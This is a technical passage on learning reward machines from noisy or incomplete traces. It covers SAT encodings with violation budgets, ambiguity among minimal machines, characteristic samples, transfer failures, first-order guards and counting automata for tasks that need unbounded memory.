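Longer tasks are harder because an example is useful only if every event in it is detected correctly. If each detection has a 0.8 probability of being correct, three in a row are correct 51 per cent of the time and five in a row 33 per cent. In the 2026 tests at this noise level, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five.

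With all the detectors noisy, the learned coffee machine did better than the hand-written one. Under noise, the probability that the hand-written machine has reached its accepting state rises a little at every step. Over a long episode these increases add up, and the agent may stop before delivering anything. With the learned machine, this probability rose more slowly. So a machine that describes the task perfectly is not always the best one for an agent with unreliable detectors.

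### Soft constraints in a SAT formula

A SAT-based learner can make a similar trade. Wu starts from a confidence oracle, a program such as a trained neural network classifier that gives every string a score $Q(w)$ between −1 and 1. The sign of the score shows whether the string belongs to the language, and its absolute value is the confidence. Wu looks for the smallest DFA whose disagreements with the oracle have a total confidence of at most $\eta$.

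Any SAT encoding for exact DFA learning can serve as the basis. In the notation of the earlier formula, each string $w$ gets a new variable $v(w)$, which is true if the DFA may violate that example:

$$x(w,q)\rightarrow f(q)\lor v(w)\quad\text{or}\quad x(w,q)\rightarrow\lnot f(q)\lor v(w),$$

depending on whether $w$ is positive or negative. One further constraint limits the total:

$$\sum_w |Q(w)|\,v(w)\leq\eta.$$

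This method fixes a budget for violations and minimises the size within it, whereas ILASP adds size and penalties together. If the budget is too small, the formula is unsatisfiable at any size. For example, if a sample contains *co* as positive with weight 9 and as negative with weight 1, every DFA violates labels with a total weight of at least 1, so no DFA fits a budget below 1.

Wu tested the method on DFAs that check whether the number of 1s in a string is divisible by $n$. For exact learning, the solver Z3's running time grew exponentially with the number of states, and it seemed to grow even faster with a small budget for violations. Gurobi, a solver for optimisation problems with whole-number variables, was much faster, but its running time also grew roughly exponentially. Wu tested only this family of languages and notes that it may be unusually difficult.

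### When the violated trace was right

The same construction works for reward machines, with one $v$ variable per trace. Apply it to the six traces from the beginning of this section, with a weight of 1 each and a budget of 1. Two states are still too few, but three are now enough, and the solver has three ways to use its budget:

| Violated trace | Rule in the resulting machine |
|---|---|
| *cco* | the true rule |
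| *occo* | for example, a second coffee cancels the first |
| *oco* | after an early office visit, the agent needs two coffees |

All three machines have the same size and the same total penalty, so the formula does not favor the true one. More recordings would help. If the agent had produced *occo* and *oco* twice each, violating either would add a penalty of 2 and exceed the budget, so a machine could violate only the faulty *cco*.

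However, counting recordings makes rare rules harder to learn. If a second coffee did spoil the delivery, the single *cco* trace would be the only evidence of it, and the solver could discard that trace in the same way. In the 2026 version of Prob-IRM, the penalties add up to 3,200 and the program drops every example with a penalty below 2, so an example with less than 1/1,600 of the total weight never reaches ILASP. Reweighting the outcomes protects examples of a rare outcome, but not a rare trace that leads to a common outcome.

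Finite penalties also remove the guarantee that the learner eventually finds the right machine. Parac and colleagues show this with a noiseless task in which the agent succeeds by visiting either *A* or *B*. The penalties add up to 10 and each transition costs 6. The correct machine has two transitions and costs 12. A machine that accepts only the more frequently visited place costs at most 11, 6 for its transition and up to 5 in penalties, so ILASP always prefers it. More data doesn't help, because the total penalty stays at 10. If the agent's visits alternate between the two places in the right pattern, ILASP switches forever between a machine for *A* and a machine for *B*. The number of episodes between switches grows exponentially, so endless switching is unlikely in practice, but the learner can still settle on one of the two wrong machines.

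An agent that can choose its actions can better judge a suspicious trace by repeating it. Suppose each reward has an independent 5 per cent chance of being flipped. If a second coffee is harmless, the chance that three new runs of *cco* all end without a reward is 1 in 8,000, so three zeros are strong evidence that a second coffee really does forfeit the reward. Repetition does not expose errors that recur, such as when a vision model misclassifies the same window in every picture.

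## Ambiguity, missing coverage and tasks beyond finite automata

Even with noiseless traces and a solver that finishes, the learner may return the wrong machine. Several equally small machines may fit the traces, the traces may leave out situations that matter later, or the task may need more memory than any finite machine has.

### Sixteen answers to two traces

The traces $t_1$ (*o* with reward 0) and $t_2$ (*co* with rewards 0, 1) require two states. They fix four of the eight entries in the machine's table:

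| State | On $c$ | On $o$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (initial) | go to $u_1$, reward 0 | next state free, reward 0 |
| $u_1$ | next state free, reward free | next state free, reward 1 |

With rewards of 0 or 1, each free entry has two possible values, so $2^4=16$ machines fit. No two differ only in their state names, because $c$ leads from $u_0$ to $u_1$ in all of them. They also behave differently, since a different reward is visible immediately and a different next state is visible at the next $o$, which earns 1 in $u_1$ and 0 in $u_0$. All 16 are minimal, so the solver may return any of them.

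A learner can expose this ambiguity by listing the solutions, adding a clause after each one to rule out the table it found. The clause is an "or" of the negations of the eight true $d$ and $o$ variables. It should leave out the $x$ variables because they can sometimes differ for the same table, so the solver could return the same machine twice. Here the solver finds 16 tables, and the formula is unsatisfiable on the 17th call.

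The learner can also use the list to choose the next trace. On *ccoo*, the 16 machines predict eight different reward sequences, two machines for each, so any result leaves at most two machines. On *coco*, ten machines predict the same sequence and the other six split into three pairs, each predicting a different sequence, so as many as ten could remain. The true rewards leave two machines for either trace, but a learner that must choose before observing the rewards should prefer *ccoo*.

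Suppose the agent produces *ccoo* with rewards 0, 0, 1, 0 and then *oo* with rewards 0, 0. Only one two-state machine is left, the resetting machine, which gives a reward of 1 for every delivery of a fresh coffee. It is still wrong, because the true machine has three states and the list contained only two-state machines. When a single solution remains, we know the smallest machine that fits the traces so far, but a later trace such as *coco* can still show that it has too few states.

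### Samples that leave one answer

A sample is characteristic for a machine if the learner returns that machine from the sample and still returns it when more correct traces are added. If the learner looks for a machine with the fewest states, the sample must rule out every other machine of the same size or smaller.

The eight traces that determined the coffee machine in an earlier section form such a sample. Three are prefixes of others, so the other five, with their true rewards, are enough: *cco*, *coco*, *ooco*, *cocco* and *cooco*.

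As before, the ending *o* separates $u_1$ from the other two states, and *co* separates $u_0$ from $u_2$. The five traces contain these comparisons and also determine the transitions. For example, the final *o* in *cco* earns a reward of 1, and only $u_1$ gives a reward on *o*, so a second coffee must leave the machine in $u_1$.

The same construction works for any minimal machine with $n$ states and $|L|$ labels. Take one string that leads to each state, extend it by each label in turn, and follow each result with a few short strings that tell the states apart. At most $n-1$ such endings are necessary, so

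$$n(n-1)(|L|+1)$$

traces are always enough. For the coffee machine this limit is 18. For five states and the 1,024 labels that ten predicates allow, it is 20,500.

Characteristic samples can therefore be fairly small, but writing one down requires knowing the machine, and the environment has to permit the traces. If every episode ends at the first delivery, *coco*, *cocco* and *cooco* cannot occur. For demonstrations without rewards, the history length of $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ from Shehab and colleagues plays a similar role.

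### What the agent never encounters

A wrong entry in the table produces a counterexample only if the agent reaches it. The guarantee from Xu and colleagues therefore covers only attainable label sequences, which is enough as long as the environment stays the same.

Suppose the agent has learned the three-state coffee machine on a floor without a mail room, and is then moved to a floor where a mail room, labeled $m$, lies between the coffee station and the office. If the alphabet already included $m$, the solver had to choose a next state and a reward for $m$ in each of the three states. All $3^3\times 2^3=216$ ways to do this fit the old traces. Only one matches the task, in which passing the mail room leaves the state unchanged and earns no reward. In the others, passing it might cancel the coffee or earn a reward.

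The state-merging algorithm of Xu and colleagues sends every missing transition to a sink state with a fixed output. If that output is 0, the machine gives no further reward to an agent that passes the mail room. A safer program would record which transitions occur in the sample and issue a warning when the machine uses any other.

This alarm would miss a second kind of gap. Compare two corridors of three cells:

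| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | start | coffee | office |
| New layout | coffee | start | office |

In the training corridor, as in the example grid from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the only route to the office passes the coffee station. If episodes end at the first delivery, a one-state machine that rewards every $o$ predicts every reward correctly, and no amount of exploration there can produce a counterexample.

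In the new layout, the agent goes straight to the office because it expects a reward of 1 after one step, but gets 0. The best policy fetches coffee first and receives its reward on the third step, for a discounted value of $0.9^2=0.81$ at the start. The alarm does not go off because every successful training run used the machine's entry for $o$.

If the agent still observes rewards in the new layout, the trace *o* with reward 0 is a counterexample and the repair can start. But if the learned machine supplies the rewards, nothing contradicts it, so the agent collects a reward for every visit without coffee and its training appears successful. Training on many random layouts makes this error less likely.

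Even within one layout, practice narrows the sample, which is why Parac and colleagues supplement it with generated traces.

### Guards that refer to kinds of objects

Some transfer failures come from the language the guards are written in. A guard that names coffee machine 3 provides no information about coffee machine 4. *FORM*, by Ardon and colleagues, uses guards in first-order logic, which can refer to "some" or "all" objects with a property.

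The agent moves through a grid of numbered, coloured checkpoints. The guard "some blue" is true when the agent is at any blue checkpoint. The guard "all yellow" becomes true once the agent has visited every yellow checkpoint since the machine entered its current state. To evaluate "all yellow", the program keeps a list of recent observations and empties it whenever the machine changes state.

These guards let one trace count as evidence about several objects, so a successful visit to one blue checkpoint can support a rule for all blue checkpoints. Guards can also make exceptions, such as "any green checkpoint except number 12". An office task would need this kind of rule if one of the coffee machines were broken.

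"All yellow" also saves states. If the agent may visit $n$ checkpoints in any order, an ordinary machine needs a state for each subset of checkpoints the agent may have visited, plus an accepting state. It therefore needs 5 states for two checkpoints and 65 for six, while the first-order machine needs three states in both cases.

The policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints still has to handle every subset, however. It receives one extra bit per checkpoint, so six checkpoints give 64 combinations. The memory has moved from the machine, where it slowed down the inference, to the agent's observations.

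Ardon and colleagues learn the machines with ILASP instead of a SAT solver. The table gives the time for the search that found the correct machine:

| Task | Ordinary guards | First-order guards |
|---|---|---|
| Visit both yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, and avoid lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Visit any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, number 7 and the goal, in that order | none within an hour | 12.8 s |

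The second task needs the same number of states with either kind of guard, and there the new guards hardly help.

To test transfer, Ardon and colleagues trained agents on the first task with two yellow checkpoints, then reused the machine in grids with four and six. Each machine state had its own policy. When they retrained the policy for visiting the checkpoints and kept the one for reaching the goal, the agents learned much faster than agents starting from scratch. When they retrained all policies from their old values, the speedup was decent with four checkpoints and marginal with six. A single policy shared by all machine states failed in the new grids. The large gain therefore depends on having separate policies and knowing in advance which of them will still work.

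These experiments also avoid an ambiguity. In a grid with two yellow checkpoints, "visit all yellow checkpoints" and "visit checkpoints 0 and 1" are satisfied by the same attainable sequences. ILASP picks the first because it gives a smaller machine, and the first was the task in the new grids. If the task had been to visit those two particular checkpoints, ILASP would still have picked the first, and the agent would have gone to four or six checkpoints instead of two. First-order guards don't help with the corridor either, because "some office" would have fit the training traces as well as $o$.

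### Why no finite machine can count parcels

Suppose an agent collects parcels ($p$) and delivers them ($d$), earning a reward of 1 whenever a delivery makes the number delivered equal the number collected. The agent earns nothing for *ppd*, and earns 1 on the final delivery of *ppdd*.

No machine with a fixed number of states $k$ can do this for every number of parcels. There are more strings in the list $p, pp, \ldots, p^{k+1}$ than states, so two of them, $p^i$ and $p^j$ with $i<j$, must lead to the same state. If $i$ deliveries follow each of them, the machine outputs the same rewards both times. But the last delivery should earn 1 after $p^i$ and 0 after $p^j$, because in the second case the agent still has $j-i$ parcels.

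If the agent can carry at most $N$ parcels at a time, $N+1$ states are enough, one for each number it may be carrying. The same argument shows that at least $N$ are necessary. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) likewise notes that an ordinary reward machine exists for each fixed value of $N$ in its counting task.

Every real episode is finite, so in a sense a finite machine is always enough. In an episode of 1,000 steps with at most one event per step, the agent can collect and deliver at most 500 parcels, so 501 states suffice. But exact solvers have struggled with 20 states, even on random samples with only two symbols. A learner trained on traces with at most three parcels at a time will also return a machine that counts only to three, and the machine's prediction for a fourth is arbitrary.

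### When finite machines are enough

Chen and colleagues, who control their Minecraft agent with DFAs, give two conditions under which DFAs suffice. Every numerical condition must be available as one of finitely many milestone predicates, such as "has 3 cobblestones". Each subtask must also succeed or fail within a fixed number of events, $H$.

The conditions guarantee that a DFA exists, because a finite alphabet allows only finitely many strings of length up to $H$ and a prefix tree can store any finite set of strings. The tree can be very large, since five symbols and a limit of ten events already allow about 12.2 million strings. The DFA can be small only if the task treats most of these histories alike.

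If the labels include a milestone predicate such as "the agent has no parcels left", a machine with one state can handle the parcel task for any number of parcels by rewarding each delivery after which the predicate is true. The machine doesn't need to count because the environment keeps track of the remaining parcels. Chen and colleagues suggest richer models, including automata with counters, for tasks that need unbounded counting or other memory that the predicates don't supply.

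### Adding a counter

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds one or more counters to a reward machine. Each counter holds a whole number that never falls below zero. A transition depends only on the state, the label and which counters are zero, and it can add a fixed amount to each counter or subtract 1 from it.

For the parcel task, two states and one counter are enough. The counter records how many parcels the agent has beyond the first:

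| State | Label | Counter | Next state | Change to counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, no parcels (initial) | $p$ | zero | $u_1$ | none | 0 |
| $u_1$, carrying | $p$ | any | $u_1$ | add 1 | 0 |
| $u_1$, carrying | $d$ | above zero | $u_1$ | subtract 1 | 0 |
| $u_1$, carrying | $d$ | zero | $u_0$ | none | 1 |

On *pppddd* the counter goes through 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the last delivery earns the reward. The same table works for a thousand parcels.

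Any ordinary reward machine is a counting automaton that never uses its counters. An automaton with two counters can in principle carry out any computation. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a stack instead, which can also record order. A stack would let a machine check, for example, that an agent returns several kinds of parcels in the reverse of the order it collected them.

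Bester and colleagues tested their automata on a task where the agent must observe one letter $N$ times, then two others once each, then a fourth $N$ times. One counting automaton covered every $N$, while the competing methods needed a separate reward machine and policy for each value and used more training steps. In an office task, the agent had to collect a random number of letters, make one coffee per letter and deliver everything. A counting automaton with three working states and two counters was enough, whereas the equivalent reward machine grew with the largest possible number of letters.

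### What the counter costs

The agent's learning problem can be large even when the automaton's table is compact, because the agent chooses actions based on its position, the machine state and the counter values together. Bester and colleagues bound each counter by the length of the longest episode times the largest increase per step. On the office grid with 108 cells and episodes of 1,000 steps, the parcel automaton allows about $108\times2\times1{,}000=216{,}000$ combinations, compared with 324 for the coffee machine. An automaton with three states and two counters allows about 324 million. Their version of Q-learning updates the Q-values for every machine state and counter value after each step, so they suggest restricting the updates to counter values that have already occurred.

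Bester and colleagues do not address how to infer the automaton from traces. They assume it is given, and in one experiment they used ChatGPT to help specify it. The task in that experiment was to collect exactly one item of mail and deliver it, so the counters never changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a language model can write a counting rule correctly.

A SAT solver would have to search a much larger space if the reward machine had a counter. With two states, two labels and one counter, the transition table has eight rows, because each pair of state and label needs one row for a zero counter and one for a positive counter. If each row can change the counter by at most 1, it has two possible next states, three counter changes and two rewards, which gives 12 options. That makes $12^8$, or about 430 million, tables, compared with 256 for a two-state machine without a counter.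 Some of the 430 million are invalid because they subtract from a zero counter. The run variables would also have to track the counter's value after every prefix.

Counters also make a preference for few states less useful. An automaton with one state and one counter fits $t_1$ and $t_2$. In this automaton, $c$ adds 1 to the counter, and if the counter is above zero, $o$ earns a reward and subtracts 1. A learner that minimized only the number of states would choose this automaton over all 16 two-state machines, although the coffee task involves no counting. The learner would need to include counters in its measure of size, but the traces do not determine how much weight a counter should have relative to a state.
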